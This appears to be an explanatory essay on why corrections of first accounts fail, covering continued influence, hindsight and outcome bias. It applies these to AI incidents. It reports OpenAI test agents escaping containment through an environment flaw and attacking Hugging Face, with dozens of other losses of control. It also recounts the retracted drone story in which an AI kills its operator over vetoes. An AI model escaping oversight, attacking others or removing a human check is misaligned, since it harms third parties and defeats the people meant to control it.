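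In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) compared a more elaborate version of this calculation with the answers of 101 people. Their model also tracks how reliable each source seems and accounts for the second source knowing what the first one said. Participants read four short news stories, including one in which a police officer attributes a crash to the driver. They also estimated how often reliable and unreliable sources would make false reports, and the researchers put the average estimates into the model. The model predicted that after a retraction, belief in the original cause would stay above its starting level, while trust in the sources would fall.

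The participants' answers depended on how the researchers asked. When they rated statements about the story, they showed the usual lingering influence. When they gave a probability for the original cause, it fell below the starting level, a larger drop than is possible under the model. Their trust in the sources did fall. Madsen and colleagues concluded that, on the probability measure, people should have kept some belief in the withdrawn claim but did not. The comparison is somewhat shaky because the researchers had to infer the starting level from another group's answers. Still, the difference between the results is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one measure.

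The Bayesian argument does not show that people who keep some belief in a withdrawn explanation have reasoned their way to it. Connor Desai and colleagues found that many participants accepted the assumptions that would make lingering belief rational, but very few could carry out the full calculation. The argument also does not justify attributing the fumes to paint in the closet after fully accepting that the closet was empty.

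If lingering belief comes mainly from reasonable doubt about the retraction, explaining how the error arose should reduce that belief. Bush and colleagues reached the same prediction from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Listeners assume that speakers have good reason for what they say, so a bare denial leaves them wondering why anyone mentioned paint. The researchers gave 116 students different versions of the warehouse correction. In one, a truckers' strike had stopped the paint and gas from being delivered. In another, the cans in the closet had turned out to hold coffee and soda.

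Bush and colleagues reported that these explanations reduced use of the withdrawn claim more than a plain denial did. They also found that a more emphatic denial, which added that nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises, could make readers suspect that the correction was untrue.

Connor Desai later tested explanatory corrections in several scenarios and found no evidence that they worked better than simple ones. The explanations may not have been convincing enough to change anyone's view of the original source. But the result weakens the argument that people hold on to withdrawn claims mainly because nobody has told them where the error came from. An organisation still has good reason to say what its first statement was based on, because careful readers need that information, but it should not expect the explanation to remove the old belief.

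### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, reach widely different estimates of how much influence remains after a correction. Researchers often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If *d* is 1, a randomly chosen member of the higher group will outscore one from the lower group about 76% of the time. If *d* is 0.1, this happens about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

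Published estimates of the influence that remains after a correction vary widely. In *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis, Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and Albarracín estimated it at a *d* of between 0.75 and 1.06. In *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of –.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1. The negative sign means that corrections did not entirely remove the false claim's influence, though the result only just reached statistical significance.

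Some of the confusion in this literature arises because researchers use similar words for different comparisons. Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how much the update contributed to the hospital's cancellations. Those who never heard the hospital's claim give an average of 2, those who heard only the claim give 6, and those who heard both the claim and the correction give 4. Researchers who ask whether corrections work will report the drop from 6 to 4, while those who ask whether false claims persist will report that 4 is still higher than 2.

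In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of false claims about science that averaged the drop in influence after a correction with the influence that remained, counting the latter as negative. A result of zero therefore means that corrections leave as much influence as they remove. In the hospital example, the average would be zero even though the correction had undone half the damage. Their overall figure was 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

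Butler and colleagues objected in 2025 that the merger had produced a misleading null result, and that 18 of 52 papers were citing it as evidence that corrections hardly work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín accepted only six of the 18. They said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect, and pointed out that the drop on its own was 0.39. They defended the merger partly on the practical grounds that only 28% of the experiments had measured both the drop and the remainder.

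Butler and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least for anyone deciding whether to issue a correction, who needs the figure of 0.39 rather than the merged figure. The merged figure also depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run, because 45% of them measured only the drop and 27% only the remainder. The misreading is easy to find. For example, a review article, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, cites a non-significant result for science-related claims as a sign that efforts to correct them were "overall not successful".

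| Analysis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | Influence removed by correction | *d* = 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | Influence left after correction | *d* = 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Influence left after correction | *r* = –.05 (*d* about 0.1) |
| Chan and Albarracín, on their 2023 data | Influence removed by correction | *d* = 0.39 |
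| Chan and Albarracín, on their 2023 data | Removed and left, averaged with opposite signs | *d* = 0.19, not significant |

The 2017 figure for the remaining influence is much larger than Walter and Tukachinsky's. Definitions do not explain the gap, much of which probably comes from which experiments each team included. How much influence can remain depends on how much the claim influenced people to begin with. In the warehouse story, the claim is especially influential because paint and gas explain nearly every later detail.

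Even within the standard experiment, the effect depends heavily on the story used. Connor Desai found it in some scenarios and not in others, and concluded that psychologists had based a general claim on a small set of unrepresentative stories. Question format may matter too. Laurent and colleagues replaced the original's open questions with fixed answers and obtained a *d* of 0.69, less than half the 1.52 from Johnson and Seifert's best-known version of the experiment, published in 1994. But they had only 44 participants, and their margin of error runs from 0.08 to 1.29, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

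Selective publication may inflate estimates of both how well corrections work and how much influence a false claim keeps afterward. In their 2023 data, Chan and Albarracín saw signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failed ones, and that those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. It is still fairly safe to conclude that corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim but often leave some of its influence in place. A company cannot use these figures to predict how many people will go on blaming the wrong cause after a particular incident.

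### What strengthens or weakens it

An official source's authority makes its errors harder to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people attribute the false claim to a credible source. The waterworks experiment is consistent with this finding, since participants who knew nothing about the accuser's record believed the accusation about as readily as those who knew he was a reliable journalist. People may therefore believe an unfamiliar spokesperson at first, and learning later that the spokesperson's employer had something to gain may not undo that impression.

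Corrections also work less well when people have heard the false claim several times or when more time has passed before the correction, according to Walter and Tukachinsky. In the 1992 warehouse experiment, an early correction helped students no more than a late one, which seems to contradict the finding about time, but they read the whole story in one sitting, so the delay lasted minutes. An official explanation may go uncorrected for weeks, giving people time to repeat it and act on it.

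Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from whoever made the original claim, perhaps because people can't then attribute the correction to a rival's motives. However, in the experiment by Madsen and colleagues, participants trusted a source less after it contradicted itself, which might make them slower to believe its next explanation. They also trusted the original source less when somebody else contradicted it, so an organisation does not protect its reputation by leaving the correction to others.

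People are also more likely to accept a correction from someone they trust. A credible corrector weakened the accusation in the waterworks experiment, and Madsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which distrust of the person retracting a claim was a main reason for disbelieving the retraction. Walter and Tukachinsky write that people more readily accept corrections that fit their general outlook. Someone who already thinks that AI companies hide their failures may dismiss a correction that clears a company and accept one that implicates it, even if the evidence for both is equally good.

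People who have thought of their own reasons for a claim are harder to correct. The 2017 meta-analysis found more persistence in experiments where participants had come up with arguments in favour of the false claim. This may matter for specialists, who can easily think of how a software update might cancel appointments and will still have that argument after the hospital retracts its announcement.

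Evidence on whether detailed corrections work better is mixed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA), recommends explaining in detail why a claim is false and says that corrections work best when they do this. But the 2017 meta-analysis found that more detailed corrections were associated with both larger drops in belief and greater persistence of the misinformation. A detailed correction gives people more reason to abandon the claim, but it may also lead them to think about it more. Alternatively, researchers may have written their most detailed corrections for the most persistent claims, in which case the detail did not cause the persistence.

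The kind of claim also matters. *Did he or didn't he?*, an article about false accusations against individuals, reports that some studies find these accusations still affect people's impressions after a retraction and others do not. It suggests that a withdrawn accusation persists mainly when it fits with other information about the person, as it usually does when it explains an event. On that view, a retraction should work against a false report that a car's safety driver was once rude to a colleague, but work less well against a false report that she was looking at her phone when the car hit someone, because that report explains the collision.

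### Official explanations of AI incidents

OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face had several features that make a claim hard to correct. It came from the organisation with the best access to the evidence, OpenAI staff repeated it in public, and five weeks passed before anyone published a competing explanation. But the outside investigators who published one offered a different cause and evidence for it, which was the method that worked best in the warehouse experiment.

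The replacement explanation is harder to follow. Readers can easily understand why an agent would steal the answers to a test, but they need to know that most of the agents already had the answers to understand why one would want to learn how the scorer worked. If a replacement needs to be about as simple as the claim it replaces, many readers may keep believing the old motive or combine it with the new one.

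It is unclear whether unfamiliarity with AI systems makes a withdrawn explanation more or less likely to persist. Most people can think of other ways for a warehouse to catch fire, but a reader who does not know how an AI agent works may have nothing to replace the official cause with. But that reader may also have only a vague picture of the incident, with fewer details that depend on the withdrawn claim. An experiment could test these possibilities by giving engineers and members of the public the same retraction, then asking both groups to explain what the system did.

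## How knowing the true cause distorts judgment of the first account

People who fully accept a correction can still misjudge the explanation it replaced. Once they know the real cause, they tend to think it was visible all along and that whoever gave the first explanation should have seen it. Much of the research on this tendency, called hindsight bias, goes back to Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

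### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics, while the British officers learned caution only after some bad defeats. Some students read only this account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended, but Fischhoff gave each group a different ending, so three of the groups read a false one. All the students then used the account to estimate how likely each ending had been.

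These are the average estimates from one version of the experiment, with 20 students in each group:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff's six versions used four different events and gave 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, though few called it certain. Measured in odds, the effect was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which matters for AI incidents because many are surprising.

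Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In another version, students who read that the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Something similar could happen at the hospital whose AI assistant cancelled 300 appointments. An engineer who knows that a wrong setting caused the cancellations will spot it at once in the installation notes, even though it was one line among hundreds.

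Thinking an event more likely after it has happened can be reasonable, since the outcome of one war can teach people something about similar wars. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who hadn't known it. Another 94 students guessed how students at other universities had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had read none, even though they knew the other students hadn't read it. Anyone who looks back in March at what the hospital's spokesman said on Monday has much the same task of working out what he could have believed without knowing the answer.

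### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The Gurkha war experiments compare people who know an outcome with people who don't, but studying memory requires asking the same people twice. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

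A common index expresses how far a memory has moved towards the outcome:

(recalled forecast − original forecast) / (outcome − original forecast)

Suppose a hospital manager says in the spring that there is a 30% chance of the new assistant causing a serious scheduling failure within a year. After the cancellations, she recalls having said 50%. The failure happened, so the outcome counts as 100%:

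(50 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 20 / 70 ≈ 0.29

The forecast she recalled is 29% of the way from her original forecast to the outcome. A score of 0 would mean that she remembered correctly, and a score of 1 would mean that she recalled having been certain. The index can mislead when the forecast was nearly right. If she had said 95% and recalled 97%, she would score 0.4 for an error of two points. People also forget their forecasts for ordinary reasons, so careful experiments include a control group that tries to recall its forecasts without learning the outcome.

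Inevitability and foreseeability are judgments about the event rather than memories of a forecast. A hidden fault may make a failure inevitable without giving anyone a way to foresee it. According to *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, researchers usually measure both judgments by comparing groups, as Fischhoff did with the Gurkha war, and use repeated questions to measure memory.

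A person can show one component of hindsight bias without the others. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations shifted about 7 points towards the outcome on the rating scale, but they rated the outcome as about 13 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before learning it. Someone who says after an AI incident that nobody could have seen it coming may therefore still misremember what they expected.

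### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.39. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it higher than one who does not about 61% of the time.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures among attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiments. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, and found a *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff about reactions to scientific results, for which FORRT gives a *d* of 0.40 with 608 participants.

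However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. Across all their comparisons, the pooled effect was *d* = 0.12. The other failed replication on FORRT's list, by Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and reported its result in nearly the same words, so the two may describe the same data. The Brazilian result gives good reason to doubt that short accounts of remote events reliably produce a large effect. It is much weaker evidence against the wider literature, where Salmen and colleagues, for example, found the bias in both kinds of experiment at once.

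### Why a good explanation may make it worse

Fischhoff suggested that people who learn an outcome immediately fit it together with everything else they know about the event, so easily that they don't notice their view has changed. Later researchers developed this into a causal-model account, in which people who learn an outcome look for earlier facts that could have caused it and link them into a chain. The better the chain explains the outcome, the more inevitable the outcome seems.

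If this is right, the bias should be weaker when the outcome depended on luck. Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991) tested this in *Hindsight and Causality*, again using the war with the Gurkhas. Participants showed less hindsight bias when a chance event, such as freak weather, explained the outcome than when a more predictable cause did, such as one side's superior discipline.

A clear and complete final report might therefore make readers less fair to the people who wrote the first statement. In August, OpenAI added causes to its account of the Hugging Face attack that make the attack easier to understand and probably make it seem more predictable. This is an inference, since the experiments used stories of a few lines rather than investigation reports.

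It also creates a dilemma for anyone writing a correction. The warehouse-fire experiments suggest that a convincing replacement may be the best way to stop people using the old explanation. But it may also, more than any other kind of correction, lead them to think that the people who gave the old explanation were foolish to believe it.

### Judging negligence after the harm

Courts often have to decide what a defendant could have foreseen, and they nearly always do so after something has gone wrong. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much this timing matters. One group of participants took part in an imaginary administrative hearing, set before any flood, and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution to protect a riverside property from flooding. Another group read parallel evidence in a trial, set after the city had declined the precaution and a flood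 had damaged the property, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

Only 24% of the people at the hearing before the flood thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of those at the trial afterwards found it negligent for not doing so. People at the trial also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been, as hindsight bias would predict, although some may simply have wanted the owner to get compensation.

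A third group also judged the city after the flood, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary trial group.

Harley, Connolly and Bernstein's *Hindsight bias and law* reviews studies on medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patents and criminal cases, and concludes that hindsight bias affects all five. A passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an effect of hindsight in the overwhelming majority of studies of negligence judgments.

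Real verdicts are harder to interpret. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) discusses the earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, and the article attributes the verdict to hindsight. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later. The article may be right, but its explanation can't be tested because there is no comparison verdict from judges who didn't know about the earthquake.

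People may also blame someone for a bad outcome without changing their minds about how likely it was. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision more highly when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, even though they knew everything relevant that the surgeon knew, including the risk. When asked, participants said that the outcome should not affect such ratings.

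This is outcome bias. At the hospital, a board member with hindsight bias would say that the wrong setting was easy to find on Monday. One with outcome bias might agree that it was almost impossible to find and still think worse of the spokesman because his guess turned out wrong. Thinking somewhat worse of him can be reasonable outside an experiment. Baron and Hershey told participants everything the surgeon knew, but the board may not know whether the spokesman asked anyone to check the logs, so his wrong answer is weak evidence that he didn't.

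### How both biases can affect the same person

A person can show both hindsight bias and the continued influence effect, even though the two seem opposed. This is possible because hindsight bias affects what people think they knew or could have known, while the continued influence effect shapes the conclusions they go on drawing.

Suppose another board member is 80% sure on Monday that the vendor's update cancelled the appointments. In March the hospital announces that the update was harmless and a wrong setting was to blame, and she accepts this. In June she shows hindsight bias by recalling that she was only 50% sure about the update. The update was not the cause, so the outcome counts as 0%, and her score on the index is (50 − 80) / (0 − 80) ≈ 0.38. At the same meeting she also shows continued influence by voting to delay the vendor's next update because "their updates cause trouble",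 an opinion she formed on Monday and never revised.

The two biases may reinforce each other. Someone who thinks she never really believed the first account has no reason to look for opinions of hers that still depend on it. This is plausible, but showing it would require an experiment that measures both biases in the same people.

There is good evidence that people underestimate how much their beliefs have changed. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams asked students whether spanking was an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, the students read a one-sided text on the subject, gave their current opinion and tried to recall their original one. Their recollections were biased towards their current opinion.

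People misremember their confidence in a similar way. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they had actually done (*d* = 0.36). People therefore probably underestimate how far a corrected official account misled them, but these experiments did not involve official accounts or retractions.

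Hindsight may also make an honest early error look like a lie, though this is less certain. Fischhoff showed that people credit others with foresight they did not have, and someone who thinks a spokesman must have known the truth may well conclude that he lied. That last step is an inference, because neither Fischhoff nor Kamin and Rachlinski asked about lying. The Hugging Face case may be an example. Someone who knows that OpenAI's agents were the attackers could see the company's inquiry to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer as a pretence, but by OpenAI's account the inquiry came two days before the alarm that led to its own agents.

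The evidence is strongest for the idea that a precaution looks obvious only after something has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski tested almost the same idea, with a flood instead of an AI failure. We can only infer that people judge a missing safeguard on an AI system in the same way, but the inference is modest.

### Was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, so the experiments on negligence are only a rough guide to how a court might go wrong.

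Bonta also says that proper safeguards could have prevented the incident (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). This is separate from whether the attack was foreseeable, because a safeguard can work against a danger that nobody had good reason to expect. To show that it was foreseeable, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack began on 11 July.

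| Evidence | When it dates from | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, over nearly a decade | Before the attack | OpenAI knew of the general danger |
| The outage that agents caused in early July, and OpenAI's repair | Before the attack | Staff knew of a weakness in the test environment, and perhaps that agents were exploiting it |
| More than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state | Reported after the attack | Depends on when OpenAI discovered each one |
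| OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | After the attack | The precaution would have helped, but not that this was clear in June |
| Other attorneys general's criticism of OpenAI's testing | After the attack | Nothing beyond the evidence they cite |

The outage is probably the best public evidence for the state. The repair shows that someone at the company had dealt with the flaw days before the attack. If staff understood that agents had been using the flaw to escape, they had good reason to expect another attempt. It would be harder to show that anyone could have expected about 700 agents to join an attack on one company. But a court may not require that, since judges in negligence cases generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its details.

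The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. To ignore a sign, someone must have seen it, which an email or incident ticket from June could prove. A missed sign, however, may be a line in a log that nobody read, and hindsight bias makes such lines look more conspicuous than they were. In a separate suit, a nonprofit makes the stronger allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

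The same care applies to the 80 or more incidents, of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) describes several of them, including ones involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, as "earlier cases". But according to the complaint, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July. If agents broke into a website in May and OpenAI found out in September, the break-in was not a warning to anyone in June, though it might still show that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

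Some public criticism judges the decision by its outcome. A coalition of attorneys general contends that the incident itself shows that OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. An escape on this scale is some evidence of weak containment, but it is less useful for judging whether the risk looked acceptable beforehand. The coalition formed its judgment knowing how the test had ended.

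An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the labs had identified it before July, that would support the state's claim that the danger was foreseeable.

Hindsight bias should matter less to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. The state says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests. A court can compare those promises with what the company was doing when it made them, without estimating how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

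### Reducing the bias

Fischhoff's later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, which fits the failure of the judge's instructions in the flood experiment. Conklin (2022) cites research on lawsuits against auditors in which attempts to find effective methods of reducing outcome bias had been "largely unsuccessful". The training in the study of remembered confidence also made no difference to hindsight bias.

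In a review, Fischhoff is more hopeful about helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time. Salmen and colleagues found that participants who had judged an outcome with hindsight lowered their estimates when they were then told to judge it with foresight. But the same people answered several times, so some may have taken the new instructions as a hint to give a different number.

Asking people to argue for other outcomes has worked better than warning them about hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the diagnosis. Those who had to write a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias than those who did not. The method can backfire if the task is too hard. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways the Gurkha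 war could have ended differently. Listing ten increased the bias, apparently because people found it difficult and concluded that no other ending had been likely.

Someone judging the hospital's first statement could therefore try to name two other causes that fitted the evidence available on Monday. Written forecasts also help, because they let people check what they expected instead of relying on memory. But someone who reads an old forecast of 30% may still think it should have been 80%.

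Courts can sometimes avoid the problem by having jurors judge a defendant's conduct before they learn what harm followed. That is hardly possible after an incident as famous as the Hugging Face attack. A more practical approach is to compare the conduct with a standard written beforehand. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and a judge could test that claim by reading the policies alongside the company's records from June and July.

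## How first accounts stay in news, incident databases and public belief

Most people learn about an AI incident from copies of the first account, such as a headline, an article based on that headline, a database entry or a chatbot's answer. Each copy has to be corrected separately, and often nobody is responsible for doing it.

### The simulated drone attack of 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator could approve or forbid each strike. By his account, the drone killed the operator because his vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

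The society published a summary of the conference on 26 May, and the story spread widely around 1 June. On 2 June the society added an update in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had taken place. The news site Vice had reported that a drone killed its operator in a simulated test, and it rewrote its headline to report that an official had misspoken.

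This correction was made under unusually good conditions, because it came from the original speaker within about a day of the story's widest coverage. But the society left the original passage in its article, where anyone could quote it without the update. Hamilton also said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, so he withdrew the claim that the test had happened but kept its lesson. A lecturer can still fairly tell the story as a hypothetical, but calling it a test repeats the withdrawn claim. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happens, so the case is better evidence of how fast a claim can spread than of how long it lasts.

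### How far corrections travel

On social media, a correction may reach far fewer people than the original claim. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a false story spread on Twitter that a young girl had died running the race. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird and colleagues counted about 44 tweets repeating the story for every tweet correcting it.

Corrections to scientific papers are easier to track, because a retraction has a date and a public notice. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) followed online attention to 3,851 retracted papers. After publication, these papers attracted more attention than similar unretracted papers. By the time of the retraction, people had largely lost interest in the findings and were mainly discussing the retraction itself. This suggests that many early readers had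 moved on before the correction appeared.

Specialists miss retractions too. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other authors may have been citing a part of the paper that was still sound, but it is unlikely that most were.

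Corrections to explanations of AI incidents probably fare no better than corrections to scientific papers. A journal attaches its notice to the paper, and bibliographic databases pass it on, but a company that revises its explanation of an incident has no similar way to attach a correction to the articles that repeated the first version. This comparison infers from science to news, and a famous incident may be an exception because reporters return to it.

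### Minab: the official denials

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People disagreed about who had fired the missiles, why anyone had aimed at a school, and whether AI was involved.

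Social media accounts that favour restoring Iran's monarchy immediately and falsely blamed a failed launch from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base, and shared a photograph as proof. New Lines Magazine reports that another user traced the photograph to Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away. It showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab.

On 7 March, a week after the strike, President Trump gave the same answer, telling reporters that in his opinion it "was done by Iran", whose munitions he called inaccurate. Two days later, a reporter asked why he was the only official in his administration saying so. He replied that he didn't know enough about it and would accept the results of the inquiry (The New York Times, 2026). The Pentagon said only that it was investigating.

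The military already had evidence against Trump's statement. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of its damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. If anyone had shown Trump the assessment, his statement was worse than premature, but no public evidence settles whether anyone had.

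The president retreated from his claim without offering another explanation, and his administration was slow to provide one. By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, it had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). By that summer, a good deal of journalism had contradicted the claim that Iran was to blame, but the government had not officially retracted it.

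### The claim that AI chose the target

The suspicion of AI started outside the government. On 4 March, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for "target identification" and other tasks. The report concerned the whole campaign and did not mention the school as a target Claude had identified.

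Two days later, the local news site This Week in Worcester applied the idea to the school. Its "immediate theory" was that an AI program had included the building because of old intelligence. A reader quoted the passage in apolloartemis's thread *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*, along with the site's admission that the logic behind the launch was unclear. Others left out that admission when they passed the story on. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* presented the theory as "findings" and connected them to a Pentagon investigation.

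*A Strike That Changed the Debate*, a separate article in Developments Today, states flatly that the Maven Smart System generated the target. Maven is Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that officers can plan strikes in a single program. Claude became part of it in late 2024, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

On 11 March officials gave the Times a different explanation. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame, but the officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They attributed it to ordinary human error in wartime and stressed that the findings were preliminary.

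Some writers soon ruled out a role for AI that had only been called unlikely. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* on 18 March that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong". A week later, the standfirst of Baker's (2026) *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* stated that language models "had nothing to do with the targeting".

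Albergotti based his argument on former officials' knowledge of how the US military normally works. A fixed site such as the Minab base would usually have come from a list that analysts had built over decades, whereas commanders mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. An AI system might even have caught the mistake, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot picked out the school, but they are weaker evidence about what happened on this occasion, and Albergotti also reported that Maven could suggest and rank targets.

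Other accounts left AI's role uncertain. On 24 March, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) described Claude as unlikely to be the "primary cause", which does not rule out a smaller role. In May, Klare still called AI's role unclear.

### Old data and a lost warning

The Times reported on 11 March that Central Command had set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the base but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images later showed a sports field, separate entrances and walls painted blue and pink. The agency's data still labelled it a military target. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, confirmed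 the use of old intelligence with two sources of their own.

An analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody changed its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine's office complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target.

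The officers who approved the target for the strike had apparently never seen the analyst's note correcting the claim, but they had a more general reason for caution. According to CNN's sources, as reported by Common Dreams, senior officers were warned that the target list relied on outdated intelligence and "bypassed" the warnings.

### AI returns to the explanation

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, those sources said that Maven had recommended attacking the site on the first day because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guards facility. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried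 out the strike.

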